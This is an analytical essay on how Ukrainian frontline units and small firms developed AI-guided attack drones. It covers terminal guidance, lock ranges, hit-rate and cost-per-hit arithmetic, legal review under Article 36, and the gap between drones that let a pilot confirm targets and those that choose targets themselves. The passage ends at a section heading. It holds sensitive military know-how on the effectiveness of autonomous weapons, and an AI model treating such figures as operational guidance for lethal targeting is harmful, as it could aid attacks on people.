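# Bottom-Up Wartime Innovation and the Governance of Autonomous Weapons

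## What bottom-up innovation, weapon autonomy and adoption capacity mean

Bottom-up wartime innovation is the creation of new weapons and ways of fighting by fighting units, volunteers and small firms close to the front, with headquarters adopting them later or not at all. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, soldiers and small workshops on both sides built cheap attack drones in very large numbers, then began to hand parts of the flying and aiming to software. Armies, governments and arms-control diplomats have since had to decide what such weapons may do and who must approve an attack.

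According to a common account of these events, soldiers invent faster than ministries can write rules, and so weapons that find and strike targets by themselves are spreading. This account combines three claims, any of which could be true while the others are false. The first is that innovation from below gives armies self-targeting weapons sooner than their own research programmes would have. The second is that autonomy develops faster than the rules. The third is that the weapons then spread to other armies and to armed groups. Each claim rests on older thinking in military history, the law of war or political science, and each is harder to test than it sounds.

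### Where new ways of fighting come from

Scholars usually use "military innovation" to mean more than a new technology. The political scientist Michael Horowitz reserves the term for significant changes in how an armed force organises itself and fights. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, gives the example of the aircraft carrier. Britain's Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918, but because it was the world's best at fighting with battleships, it used the carrier's aircraft as spotters for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and used the carrier as a mobile airfield. That use transformed naval war, so by Horowitz's definition the innovation was theirs. Horowitz judged in 2018 that no military use of artificial intelligence yet met this standard. Herzog and Kunertova (2024), in *NATO and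 Emerging Technologies*, report a wider usage that includes anything from adapting existing equipment to changing an army's core skills, as long as troops work differently in the field and fight better as a result.

For a long time, researchers looked for the source of such changes at the top. *Military Innovation Studies* (Griffin, 2017), following Adam Grissom's 2006 survey, describes four schools of thought. In a 1984 book comparing British, French and German doctrine between the world wars, Barry Posen traced innovation to civilian leaders working with unconventional officers, or "mavericks". The other three schools attributed it to rivalry between the army, navy and air force, competition between branches of a single service, or military culture.

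The central work on competition within a service is Stephen Rosen's *Winning the Next War* (1991), which separates innovation in peacetime from innovation in wartime. Rosen drew mainly on American policy between 1905 and 1960, and also on the British tank of the First World War. In peacetime, respected senior officers conclude that the world has changed and develop a new theory of victory, an account of how their side will win the next war. They turn it into everyday tasks and open promotion paths for younger officers who are good at them. This process is slow, but it has worked. In wartime, the fog of war and the urgency of combat make innovation harder. Rosen argues that a service at war must first redefine success and learn what to measure, and must build new intelligence and routines while it fights. On his evidence, innovation seems easier in peacetime. He also finds that tight budgets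 do not make peacetime innovation harder, and that neither better intelligence about future enemies nor civilian leaders have much influence on it.

In 2006, Grissom criticized all four schools for looking at innovation from the top down. Researchers had learned far more about changes that begin with senior officers and civilian policy-makers than about those that begin in field formations, the units that conduct operations. The German 88 mm gun is an example of a change that began in the field. Engineers began designing it in 1928 to shoot down aircraft, but crews of the Condor Legion, Germany's force in the Spanish Civil War, used it against Soviet-built tanks. The German army dismissed the gun for that role in a 1937 review of its anti-tank weapons, but it became one of the most feared tank killers of the Second World War.

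Whether an innovation counts as bottom-up depends on the level from which it is viewed. *Contemporary American Military Innovation*, in Small Wars Journal, classes Posen's account as top-down and Rosen's as bottom-up. A reforming admiral ranks below the cabinet, but to soldiers in a trench the admiral is part of headquarters. The narrower sense is the useful one for drones. In this sense, a bottom-up innovation is a new weapon or method that starts with fighting units, volunteers or small firms rather than headquarters. This definition is slightly broader than Grissom's because it includes civilians.

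Theo Farrell of King's College London supplied some of the missing theory. His *Improving in War* (2010) uses military plans, post-operation reports and interviews to follow British brigades through the campaign in Helmand, southern Afghanistan, from 2006 to 2009. Each brigade adapted by trying different ways of using combat power. Farrell argues that war forces armies to adapt because they otherwise risk defeat. According to a summary on The Cove, an Australian Army website, an army may improve by undertaking a major reorganisation, making minor changes or simply applying its existing routines more firmly.

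Griffin recounts two criticisms of the British army's adaptation in Helmand. Anthony King questioned its depth, and Sergio Catignani suggested that soldiers who solve their own problems well through informal networks may remove the pressure on the institution to learn. Their solutions can also leave with them when the unit goes home. Raphael Marcus studied one attempt at a remedy, the Israeli army's effort during its conflict with Hezbollah to replace ad hoc learning with a formal system for managing tactical knowledge. *Tactical Innovation in the Military* (Greco, 2025) finds that most American effort still goes into innovation at the level of the services and above, so the imbalance that Grissom described persists, at least in Washington.

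Rosen and Farrell disagree less than they seem to, because Rosen asks when a whole service changes its way of winning, while Farrell asks how a brigade gets better at its current task. It is unclear whether enough small adaptations, made quickly enough, ever add up to a service-wide change. The claim that innovation from below speeds up autonomy therefore needs evidence both that a unit or small firm was first to use some autonomous function and that the wider force adopted it sooner as a result. The claim must also hold up against another explanation, which is that jamming (radio interference that cuts the link between a drone and its operator or blocks satellite navigation) gives any army a reason to make its drones less dependent on people, regardless of who invents the technology.

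### Autonomy, one function at a time

An uncrewed weapon has nobody aboard, but it is not necessarily autonomous. A pilot at another location flies the MQ-9 Reaper, an American armed drone, and decides when to fire. Horowitz points out that an autonomous Reaper would look the same from outside and differ only in its software. Conversely, a crewed warship may carry a defensive gun that detects and shoots at incoming missiles by itself once a sailor switches it on.

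Horowitz acknowledges that the terms have no settled definitions, then offers his own. An automatic system responds mechanically, as when a tripwire sets off an explosive. An automated system works through several pre-programmed steps. An autonomous system pursues a goal within limits its programmers set, with some latitude in how it gets there.

A weapon's autonomy is more usefully described by which functions are automated. An attack involves four: navigating to the place, recognising what is there, choosing what to attack, and striking it. Engineers can automate any one of them and leave the rest to people. The US Navy's experimental X-47B could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself, which is autonomy in navigation. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, set out to analyse drone video with image-recognition algorithms, which automates recognition but not navigation or striking.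 A tripwire charge strikes automatically without recognising what set it off.

The same holds for a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap attack drone that a pilot flies through its onboard camera. In the basic version, the pilot performs all four functions. With terminal guidance, software takes over navigation for the last stretch of the flight, usually to a target that a person has picked. With automatic target recognition, software detects and classifies possible targets in the camera image, and may mark a tank on the screen before the pilot has noticed it, but the pilot still chooses the target. The drone becomes an autonomous weapon only when the software also picks one of the marked objects and the drone attacks it without anyone confirming. The airframe, camera and explosive may be the same in all these versions.

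Human approval, often called keeping a "human in the loop", is a requirement that a person confirm each target before the attack. Horowitz notes that fighting at machine speed can greatly raise the pace of operations even where humans still make the final decision. A person who confirms targets at that pace may exercise less judgement than the people who wrote the requirement intended.

Reports about particular weapons often blur these functions together. Herzog and Kunertova write that Russia's KUB-BLA attack drone, made by Kalashnikov, depends on AI algorithms to identify targets autonomously. That description covers recognising targets but doesn't establish whether the drone also chooses and strikes them without its operator, which determines whether it is an autonomous weapon. Horowitz calls South Korea's SGR-A1, built to protect the demilitarised zone against attack from the North, "semi-autonomous",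 a term that doesn't specify which functions are autonomous.

### Doctrine, legal review, treaties and the governance lag

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, covers every weapon from its first day in use, including autonomous ones. Attackers must distinguish civilians from fighters and must call off an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. People disagree about whether autonomous weapons also need their own rules. States have three instruments for writing such rules.

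Doctrine, a military's official teaching and rules on how its forces fight, is the quickest to introduce. A command can issue it in weeks and enforce it through ordinary discipline, but can also drop it just as fast. The enemy has no duty to follow it.

Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions is the basis for national legal review of new weapons. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. In practice, reviewers check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether troops can direct it at a military target. If the weapon passes only under certain conditions, reviewers can set limits on its use. Each state chooses its own procedure and need not publish the results, and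 no international body checks them. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the Protocol. The United States is not, but the Pentagon reviews its weapons under its own policy.

Article 36 suits a weapon that moves from laboratory to procurement office to depot, because officials can call in lawyers at each stage. A hobby drone that a platoon arms in a cellar skips most of those stages. The state must still review it, but its lawyers may first see the weapon after months of use. Software makes review harder. If the remotely piloted and autonomous versions of a drone can look identical, an update to a drone already in service may change its legal character, and someone in the ministry has to notice that it needs a fresh review. Reviewers must also be able to say how the software will behave. Horowitz lists predictable and explainable operation among the things that lead senior officers to trust a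 technology, and a lawyer who has to approve a weapon has at least as much reason to want it.

Treaties are the slowest way to govern autonomous weapons, but the only one that can bind both sides of a war. Diplomats have discussed these weapons since 2013 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a text. In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz argues that, paradoxically, the greater a technology's potential impact and the more actors it affects, the harder it is to create effective and binding regulation. He puts more weight on norms of behaviour and measures that build trust between states.

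Governance lag is the time between a weapon's first combat use and the first rule that governs it. If troops first use a weapon in March of one year and the ministry issues its first order about it in September of the next, the lag is 18 months. The date of first use can be uncertain because armies often keep first uses secret and manufacturers may claim a combat debut prematurely to increase sales. The first rule may be anything from a page of instructions to a full treaty, so a short lag can accompany a weak rule. The lag also does not measure compliance. It is negative when states regulate a weapon before anyone has used it in battle.

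The second claim appears in its plainest form in the title of an article by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, which the Council on Foreign Relations listed in February 2026. Even a long lag in Ukraine would not show that bottom-up innovation had caused it. That would require shorter lags for weapons developed by ministries and large arms firms, and states may well have always been slow.

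### Which armies can adopt which weapons

*The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz, 2010) offers a theory of how innovations spread. To adopt one, a state or armed group needs the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can make the changes in recruiting, training or operations that the innovation requires. Together these make up the state's or group's adoption capacity. States must also know about the innovation, but once they do, money and organisation mostly determine how they respond, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of the book.

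Financial intensity depends on both how much an innovation costs per unit and how far civilian industry already makes its parts. Stealth technology has only military uses, so few actors invest in it and those who do keep it secret. Railways gave nineteenth-century armies a new way to move troops, but merchants also wanted them for freight, and the tracks spread so widely that no country could hold a lasting lead. Training an advanced algorithm can take a great deal of computing power, but running it takes far less, and, as Horowitz notes, others may get it through trade or hacking without paying for the training.

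Organisational capital is an organisation's ability to change its recruiting, training and ways of fighting. An innovation requires more of it if it disrupts what Horowitz calls the critical task, which is what a force believes it exists to do, or if it threatens the people with the highest status. Algorithms that help analysts spot missile launches don't change the status of an air force's fighter pilots. Horowitz judges that replacing a small fleet of F-35s with swarms of cheap drones, with one pilot overseeing many aircraft, would be extremely disruptive for the American military. Forces that are younger, spend more on research and take a broad view of their task tend to cope better.

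Putting the two variables together gives four combinations.

| Cost | Reorganisation | What Horowitz's theory predicts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Very few adopt; the rest counter it or ally with a state that has it | Carrier warfare |
| High | Low | Rich states adopt and widen their lead; others follow if the cost falls | Nuclear weapons |
| Low | High | Halting spread; small or new actors may overtake established ones | Blitzkrieg, suicide bombing |
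| Low | Low | Fast, wide spread; little lasting advantage for the first user | No case study in the 2010 book |

Aircraft carriers show how hard the first combination is. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed, and most countries have preferred submarines and anti-ship missiles, which can threaten carriers without the need to operate them. Nuclear weapons are different, because even a rudimentary bomb confers enormous power and an army can acquire one without reorganizing itself. The barrier was their cost, which has fallen as knowledge has spread. Many states that could have built them relied on their alliance with the United States instead.

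When an innovation needs little money but a lot of organisational change, wealth can be a handicap. JJ Sutherland, a management writer who has also covered war, quotes the book's prediction that innovations like blitzkrieg "will spread haltingly". Suicide bombing followed this pattern among armed groups. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, both long established and successful by their own standards, never adopted it, but al-Qaeda did. Horowitz, in *The diffusion of military power*, the dissertation behind the book, attributes the difference to the organisational change the tactic requires. Bureaucratic groups have more people who can veto a new method, and suicide bombing kills members whose experience the group needs. Similarly, the arrival of the dreadnought battleship before the First World War helped Germany gain on Britain, because Germany had no large, outdated fleet to replace.

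The last row of the table is the least tested, because none of the book's four case studies covers an innovation that is both cheap and easy to adopt. Battlefleets, carriers and nuclear weapons were all expensive, and suicide bombing demanded a new kind of organisation. A small attack drone may not belong in that row, though most people would put it there. Each drone is cheap, but an army that wants to use thousands of them every day needs pilots, workshops, suppliers who can change a design within weeks, and commanders who plan around the drones. Those needs could move the drone up a row. Anyone who claims that autonomous weapons spread therefore has to specify whether the hardware, the software or the way of fighting spreads.

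Scholars dispute how well the theory has done in its own tests. Gilli and Gilli (2015), in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, object in particular to measuring an armed group's flexibility by its age. Horowitz has acknowledged a related danger in arguments about military culture, namely that it can be hard to tell whether an organisation can adopt something until it has tried. Anyone using the theory to forecast has to rate a weapon's demands and a force's flexibility before looking at which forces adopted it.

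## AI guidance on Ukraine's small attack drones

Software first took over the last few hundred metres of flight on Ukraine's FPV drones. Small Ukrainian firms began work on this terminal guidance soon after the invasion of 2022. The most detailed account is Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in early 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. She interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, so most of the report's numbers are estimates by people who use or sell the drones.

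### Why jamming made guidance worth having

A basic FPV drone needs two radio links, one to carry the pilot's commands and one to send back the camera's picture. A jammer drowns them out by broadcasting strong noise on the same frequencies. According to CSIS, Russian units use large sets with their own generators to disrupt links over wide areas, and small portable ones to protect a single valuable piece of equipment within about 200 to 300 metres. The small sets cause the attacker the most trouble, because the picture fails just as the drone closes in. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, says Ukrainian jammers also interfere with Ukrainian drones.

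Terrain and signal delay, like jamming, can disrupt a pilot's control in the last seconds of an attack. Hills and buildings block radio signals, and a drone often drops behind them as it descends towards its target. The signal can also lag by two to three seconds. A truck doing 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres in that time, so the pilot is steering towards where the truck was.

A computer on the drone avoids these problems once it can see the target, because it needs no radio link. If it takes over more than 300 metres away, the drone is still beyond the portable jammer's reach. The lock range, the distance at which the software can lock onto a target, therefore determines how useful the guidance is. Software that locks at 300 metres has no margin, while software that locks at 500 metres has 200 metres to spare.

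### An attack, step by step

Drone makers told CSIS that one of the most widely used guidance systems is the VGI-9. Before launch, the crew enters a PIN. Russian troops who recover the drone cannot use its targeting function without it. The pilot then flies manually towards the target area while monitoring the signal strength. If jamming overwhelms the signal, the pilot switches on a cruise mode that holds altitude, speed and direction, so the drone flies through the jammed area instead of crashing.

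The pilot next searches for the target, often after a reconnaissance drone has found something. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) describes a strike by Yasni Ochi ("Clear Eyes"), the drone unit of Ukraine's 13th Khartiia Brigade, in which a scout drone spotted movement at a tree line and the crew then launched an attack drone about 20 kilometres from the vehicle the scout had found. The attack drone's pilot looks for the target on a live picture with a magnified inset. If the drone has automatic target recognition, markers on the screen point to possible targets.

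The pilot now decides whether the object is a target, makes the judgements that international humanitarian law requires of an attacker, and then starts the lock with one switch. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test flight outside Kyiv in which a pilot with the call sign Professor selected a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. The pilot saw a red flash on the monitor and let go of the control stick, and the drone flew to the car by itself. The system tested, the TFL-1, uses one algorithm to track the target and another to fly the drone, while a neural network redraws the target's outline as it moves.

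Once locked on, a drone can now hit its target even if it loses the signal. While the link holds, a VGI-9 pilot can still nudge the drone towards a tank's thinner armour, but if it fails, nobody can call off the attack, even if civilians come into view. The time between lock and impact is short, since a drone fast enough to catch a vehicle doing 80 km/h covers 500 metres in less than 23 seconds. Human approval is therefore a single decision, often based on a poor analogue picture, that the pilot may be unable to reverse.

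An AI-guided drone usually lands within what operators call a "reasonable impact radius", so it will probably hit a tank, but not necessarily at its weakest point. A gust near the ground can push the drone off course, and a Ukrainian serviceman with the call sign Bison pointed out in *Ukraine's Pursuit of Drone Autonomy*, published by Ukraine's Arms Monitor, that the algorithm cannot bring it round for a second pass.

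### The products and what they leave to a person

The TFL-1 comes from The Fourth Law, a Kyiv company whose founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, previously sold pet cameras. Pilots of the 58th Separate Motorised Infantry Brigade have flown with it since March 2025, according to Tech.eu's *The Fourth Law secures funding for autonomous defencetech robotics* (2025). By July, the state had codified the company's products, as Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding* (2025) reports. Codification lists a product in the military's catalogue and makes it easier to buy in quantity. Official adoption of the TFL-1 therefore came at most four months after the first reported use by a brigade.

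NORDA Dynamics, founded in 2024 by volunteers who had long helped the army, makes a rival module called Underdog. ZIR, another Ukrainian firm, sells a kit whose software finds targets by itself. The Bumblebee is a complete drone from Swift Beat, a company owned by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. LB.ua's interview *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* ("It is no longer possible to stop the development", 2026) cites the Khartiia Brigade's March 2026 description of the Bumblebee, in which the AI picks one object out of an entire base, locks on and steers the drone to the hit, with or without a pilot.

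| System | Price and performance | Scale of use, and who supplied the figure | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFL-1 | $50 to $100 for the module; locks at 400 to 500 m | Dozens of military units, according to NPR | Picks the target and starts the lock |
| Underdog | Fits multicopters and fixed-wing drones | "Tens of thousands" of combat uses of the firm's modules, according to its chief executive | Designates the target |
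| VGI-9 | Hits vehicles moving at up to 80 km/h | Among the most widely used, according to drone makers | Confirms the target and starts the lock |
| ZIR | Locks at 1 km; hits vehicles moving at up to 64 km/h | Presets for standard 7- to 10-inch quadcopters, according to CSIS, which gives no number in use | Whether to attack; software detects the target |
| Bumblebee | Works under jamming | In use with the Khartiia Brigade | Depends on whether a pilot is connected |

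Most claims about scale come from the companies selling the technology. DroneXL (2025) reports that NORDA's chief executive, Nazar Bihun, gave the figure for combat uses when the firm announced an investment. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Drone Maker TFL Secures Funding from EU, US, and Canadian Investors* repeats The Fourth Law's statement that it designed the TFL-1 for production at hundreds of thousands a month, a measure of intended capacity rather than deliveries. CSIS has a firmer number for the army's purchases. In 2024 Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine built that year.

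*Дрони з ШІ самі знаходять і знищують цілі* (Шподарева, 2026) reports a September 2026 defence ministry announcement that the armed forces now use more than 70 systems with AI or machine vision to strike targets, and that hits with AI guidance have risen tenfold since January. The increase does not show what share of hits used AI guidance, because the January number may have been very small.

TFL-1, Underdog and VGI-9 are not autonomous weapons, because the pilot chooses what they attack. ZIR is closer to being one. CSIS lists infantry, civilian cars and minivans among the objects its software can identify. Soldiers do travel in civilian cars, but recognising a minivan does not reveal who is inside, and a pilot who sees a box around one may assume it carries soldiers. The Bumblebee flying without a pilot may or may not be an autonomous weapon, depending on whether a person chose the object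 before the link went down or the software chose it. LB.ua also reports that, according to an analysis of the wreckage, a Russian Molniya drone that killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 had chosen its target itself.

The Fourth Law's published plan has five stages: terminal guidance, terminal guidance for bombing, target detection and engagement, navigation without GPS, and automatic take-off and landing. The third stage would remove the pilot's choice if the company sold it without a confirmation step. CSIS found no fielded system in early 2025 that could reliably find, select and attack targets alone. It also found that Ukraine had not defined autonomous weapons in law or policy, and that officials were still drafting procedures for using the new modules. Human approval then depended on military practice and on how each firm designed the controls. The ministry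 stated in its 2026 announcement that a person makes the decision to use a weapon.

### How often guided drones hit

Operators told CSIS that most small FPV missions succeed only 10 to 15 percent of the time, and that even very skilled pilots reach only 30 to 50 percent. CSIS estimates that autonomous navigation on the final approach raises the success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on these figures, but they are not based on a count of launches. CSIS describes the gain as three to four times, which is correct only if the starting rate is about 20 percent. A rise from 15 to 75 percent would be fivefold.

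The comparison may also overstate the software's benefit because crews choose when to use guidance. They will tend to use it when the target is large, clear and in the open, and such targets are easier to hit by hand too. Separating the effect of guidance from that of target choice would require sending guided and unguided drones against similar targets on the same days.

Makers report smaller gains in combat than the interviewees do. In Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones*, Azhnyuk claims a two- to fourfold improvement, which would raise a 15 percent success rate to between 30 and 60 percent. Hit rates are higher in trials. All of the first ten test launches of the TFL-1 hit, according to RBC-Ukraine, a news agency relaying a report in Le Monde. If the true hit rate were 75 percent, ten hits in a row would happen in about one in 18 such trials,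 so conditions in the trial were probably easier than at the front.

The ministry's own trial in September 2026 was stricter. Seven companies had to fly a drone for two kilometres, detect and lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres, and hit it after the pilot had let go of the controls. Each had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six passed, and the ministry recommended their systems for purchase. A system that hits three times in four would pass such a test 84 percent of the time, so six passes out of seven fits the CSIS figure well. But a system that hits only half the time would still pass half the time, so three attempts per company are too few to tell good systems from middling ones.

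Reported lock ranges also call for caution. CSIS reports that recognition ranges grew from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in good conditions. But NPR reported in October 2026 that the TFL-1 still takes over for only the last 500 metres, and the ministry also set its minimum at 500 metres. One kilometre seems closer to what the better systems can do than to what a typical crew gets.

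### What a hit costs

If each launch independently has the same chance p of hitting, a crew needs on average 1/p drones per hit, which is 6.7 drones at p = 0.15 and 1.3 at p = 0.75. This roughly agrees with CSIS's interviewees, who said that guidance cuts the number of drones per target from eight or nine to one or two.

The cost per hit is the number of drones used per hit multiplied by the price of a drone. *Ukraine Kills Russia's $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone* (Chiu, 2026) puts the price of an ordinary drone at $400. The Vyriy-10-TFL-1, a guided drone made by Vyriy and The Fourth Law, costs 18,500 hryvnias, or about $450. These prices are consistent with the makers' statement that guidance adds about 10 percent to the cost of a drone.

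| Drone and crew | Price | Chance of a hit | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drone, average pilot | $400 | 15% | 6.7 | $2,670 |
| Ordinary drone, very skilled pilot | $400 | 40% | 2.5 | $1,000 |
| Guided drone, CSIS estimate | $450 | 75% | 1.3 | $600 |
| Guided drone, low end of the maker's claim | $450 | 30% | 3.3 | $1,500 |
| Guided drone whose guidance does not help | $450 | 15% | 6.7 | $3,000 |

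The module raises the drone's price by an eighth, so to pay for itself it only has to raise the chance of a hit by an eighth, from 15 to about 17 percent. Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Brave1, the government's defence technology accelerator, gave a higher cost of about $150 per drone in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, but even that puts the break-even point at only about 21 percent. Guidance helps a very skilled pilot much less than an average one, so units short of experienced pilots have the most reason to buy it.

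Averages understate the benefit of AI guidance for a crew that must stop a particular vehicle. To be 90 percent sure of at least one hit, the crew needs 15 drones if each has a 15 percent chance of hitting, but only two if each has a 75 percent chance. Every extra launch also gives Russian reconnaissance more time to find the crew. These figures assume that launches are independent, which makes ordinary drones look better than they are, because a jammer that stops the first will usually stop the second.

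Ukraine's state reward scheme strengthens the incentive to use AI guidance. Units earn points for confirmed kills and spend them on equipment. A kill with a guided drone earns one extra point, worth roughly 10,000 hryvnias, while guidance adds about 1,700 hryvnias to the price of a Vyriy drone. A crew that destroys its target on one launch in six therefore recovers about all of the added cost through the bonus, even if guidance doesn't improve its aim. The bonus also gives units a reason to switch guidance on and record that they did, which may account for some of the tenfold rise in AI-guided hits.

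An army that already flies FPV drones needs little reorganisation to adopt AI guidance. Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, according to CSIS, whereas flying an FPV drone by hand takes long practice. Fitting a kit such as ZIR's to a new type of drone takes several weeks to a month. In terms of Horowitz's adoption theory, the guidance module by itself requires little money or organisational capital.

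### What soldiers hold against it

The first wave of AI guidance failed commercially. Viktor Sakharchuk, chief executive of the Ukrainian firm Twist Robotics, told Euromaidan Press that Ukrainian units first used AI-guided drones on a large scale in March 2024 and that interest had fallen sharply by June. A company had sold cheap do-it-yourself kits without training, units configured them badly, and the drones missed. Soldiers who had paid for the upgrade themselves did not want to pay again, and many decided the money was better spent on another ordinary drone. They were right by the arithmetic above, because guidance that does not work raises the cost of every hit.

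Complaints continued into 2025. Bohdan, a pilot in the 110th Separate Mechanized Brigade whose unit had tested AI targeting, called it "still raw, unfinished tech" and said it struggled with vehicles on uneven ground. Heorhii Volkov, the commander of Yasni Ochi, told Euromaidan Press that trees confuse the software and that it can mistake a puddle with a metallic glint for a vehicle, so his crews double-check the automatic locks. They found it most useful when the target was already burning and easy to see. Makarchuk said at the time that the share of drones hitting their targets was falling constantly, which suggests that countermeasures were improving faster than crews could adapt.

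The effects of bad weather and decoys are harder to assess. Most recognition software depends on cameras, which work less well in fog, rain, snow and darkness. CSIS reports that AI helps to see through camouflage, but also that inflatable tanks and dummy guns confuse the algorithms. Both may be true at different times, because each new decoy works until developers retrain the software on footage of it. Each system therefore needs a steady supply of new combat video to keep its advantage.

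Lyuba Shipovich, who heads the Ukrainian volunteer organisation Dignitas, gave a different reason for caution. She said crews generally avoid AI targeting close to the front because they risk hitting their own side, and that it works best against fixed targets such as radars and jamming stations 40 to 120 kilometres away, where no Ukrainian troops are nearby.

The 2026 evidence answers some of these objections. The ministry tested its seven systems on moving armour because that was a known weakness, and most succeeded. NPR found dozens of units using a drone of the type Bohdan's comrades had doubted. Nobody has published comparable results for forests, strong wind or decoys, the conditions Volkov and Bison complained about.

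### Fibre-optic cable as a rival answer

A fibre-optic drone unrolls a thin cable behind it as it flies. The pilot's commands and the camera's picture travel through the cable instead of by radio, so neither jamming nor hills can block them. Russia fielded such drones in 2024 and used them to retake most of the territory that Ukraine had captured in Russia's Kursk region that August. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, argued in 2025 that Ukrainian industry had concentrated on last-mile AI targeting, while Russia had found a simpler and far more effective solution in fibre optics.

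Ukrainian units have since moved the same way. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*, reports that fibre-optic models now account for 70 percent of the drones the National Guard uses, up from about 20 percent. In 2025, Azhnyuk expected most frontline drones to carry autonomy systems within six to nine months. In the National Guard at least, fibre-optic control spread faster than autonomy, unless many of its fibre-optic drones also carry a guidance module.

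Cable-guided drones weaken the idea that jamming by itself pushes armies towards autonomous weapons. The cable link cannot be jammed, and the pilot stays in control until impact and can turn the drone away if a child comes into view. But the drone has to carry the reel, which uses weight that could have gone to battery or explosive, and it cannot fly further than the cable reaches.

Cable does nothing about the shortage of people, however. Each drone still needs a trained pilot for the whole flight, and Ukraine has far fewer soldiers to draw on than Russia. A wide range of officers and industry officials told CSIS that their main aim is to take people out of direct combat. The start-up Swarmer sells software that lets several drones decide among themselves which strikes first, cutting the crew for such an attack from nine people to three. Units had used it more than 100 times by late summer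 2025. Cable might have been enough if jamming were the only problem, but the shortage of soldiers gives Ukraine a reason to keep automating even if jammers become useless.

### Interceptor drones

An interceptor is a drone that destroys other drones in flight, usually by ramming them or exploding close by. Ukraine needs large numbers of them because Russia sends attack drones in waves, some now with jet engines. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) includes footage from the Sting S, an interceptor by the Ukrainian maker Wild Hornets, targeting a Russian Geran-5. The 55 percent is the share of jet drones that Ukraine brings down, so it does not measure how well interceptors do on their own or how much of their flight is automatic.

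Manual control is less useful for intercepting aerial targets than for ground attack because of the speeds involved. Ukraine's Arms Monitor describes a system from the Ukrainian company Amazing Drones meant to detect and intercept aerial targets autonomously at speeds of up to 300 km/h. A target at that speed moves 167 metres during a two-second signal delay. Manual control is also hard to scale, since 700 interceptors need 700 pilots. The Fourth Law plans sentry drones that would wait in front of a trench, watch the sky through their cameras and take off by themselves when an enemy FPV drone approaches.

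The case for human approval is also weaker for interceptors, because the target has nobody on board. The software does not have to tell a soldier from a farmer, though it can still mistake a friendly drone or a crewed aircraft for an enemy drone, and wreckage can fall on a town. Navies accepted automatic guns against incoming missiles for similar reasons. Interceptors are therefore a likely first place for Ukraine to drop the confirmation step. That change may be hard to limit to aerial targets, since the network on The Fourth Law's drones already recognises flying objects as well as cars and tanks.

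Russia could also adapt by changing its drones' flight patterns or programming them to swerve when an interceptor comes near, which would make software designed for targets that fly straight less effective.

### Ground robots

In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, without sending any infantry. CSIS calls it the first fully unmanned operation. Dozens of ground robots, some with machine guns, cleared mines and fired on the positions while FPV drones attacked from above. The attack destroyed the positions, and the surviving robots drove back behind Ukrainian lines. People steered all the machines by remote control, so the attack showed that an army can keep its soldiers out of an assault without giving any decision to software.

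Ground vehicles lagged well behind aerial drones in autonomy at that time. CSIS found that Ukrainian firms had barely begun to put autonomous navigation on ground vehicles, which cost more than FPV drones and must find a way around the ditches, rubble and mud that drones fly over. Ground robots are nonetheless taking over more frontline work, mainly delivering supplies that crews otherwise carry five to seven kilometres on foot under Russian drone surveillance. Yevhen, a pilot in Yasni Ochi, told CEPA that there were still not enough robots.

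Russia also uses ground robots, and they have become a regular target. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026) reports that, by Ukraine's own count, drones hit over 3,000 of them between January and mid-September, including more than 500 in August. The August figure is above the period's average of about 350 a month, so either Russia is sending more robots or Ukrainian drones are finding them more often. Drones now make over 95 percent of battlefield strikes, according to former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, cited in Thomas's *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (2026), and much of the fighting over supply routes already takes place between machines.

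On the ground, software may take on more of the aiming before it takes on more of the driving. Ukrainian firms fit automatic target recognition to turrets that units can mount on trucks or ground robots, and CSIS reports that it makes the turrets markedly more accurate. A robot with a machine gun will often face infantry, some of whom may be trying to surrender, and the law protects them once they do. Software trained to recognise infantry may not recognise surrender, so the operator's confirmation matters more on an armed ground robot than on an interceptor.

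## How Ukraine's units, firms and ministry turn improvisations into mass supply

Since 2022 Ukraine has built a supply chain to spread one unit's drone improvements to the rest of the army. Frontline workshops and volunteers supply many of the ideas, private firms make the products, and the state approves and buys them, increasingly letting units choose what they receive. The speed of this chain matters to the claim that innovation from below brings autonomous weapons sooner, because a workshop's invention changes little until someone makes it in quantity.

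### From a workshop to a state order

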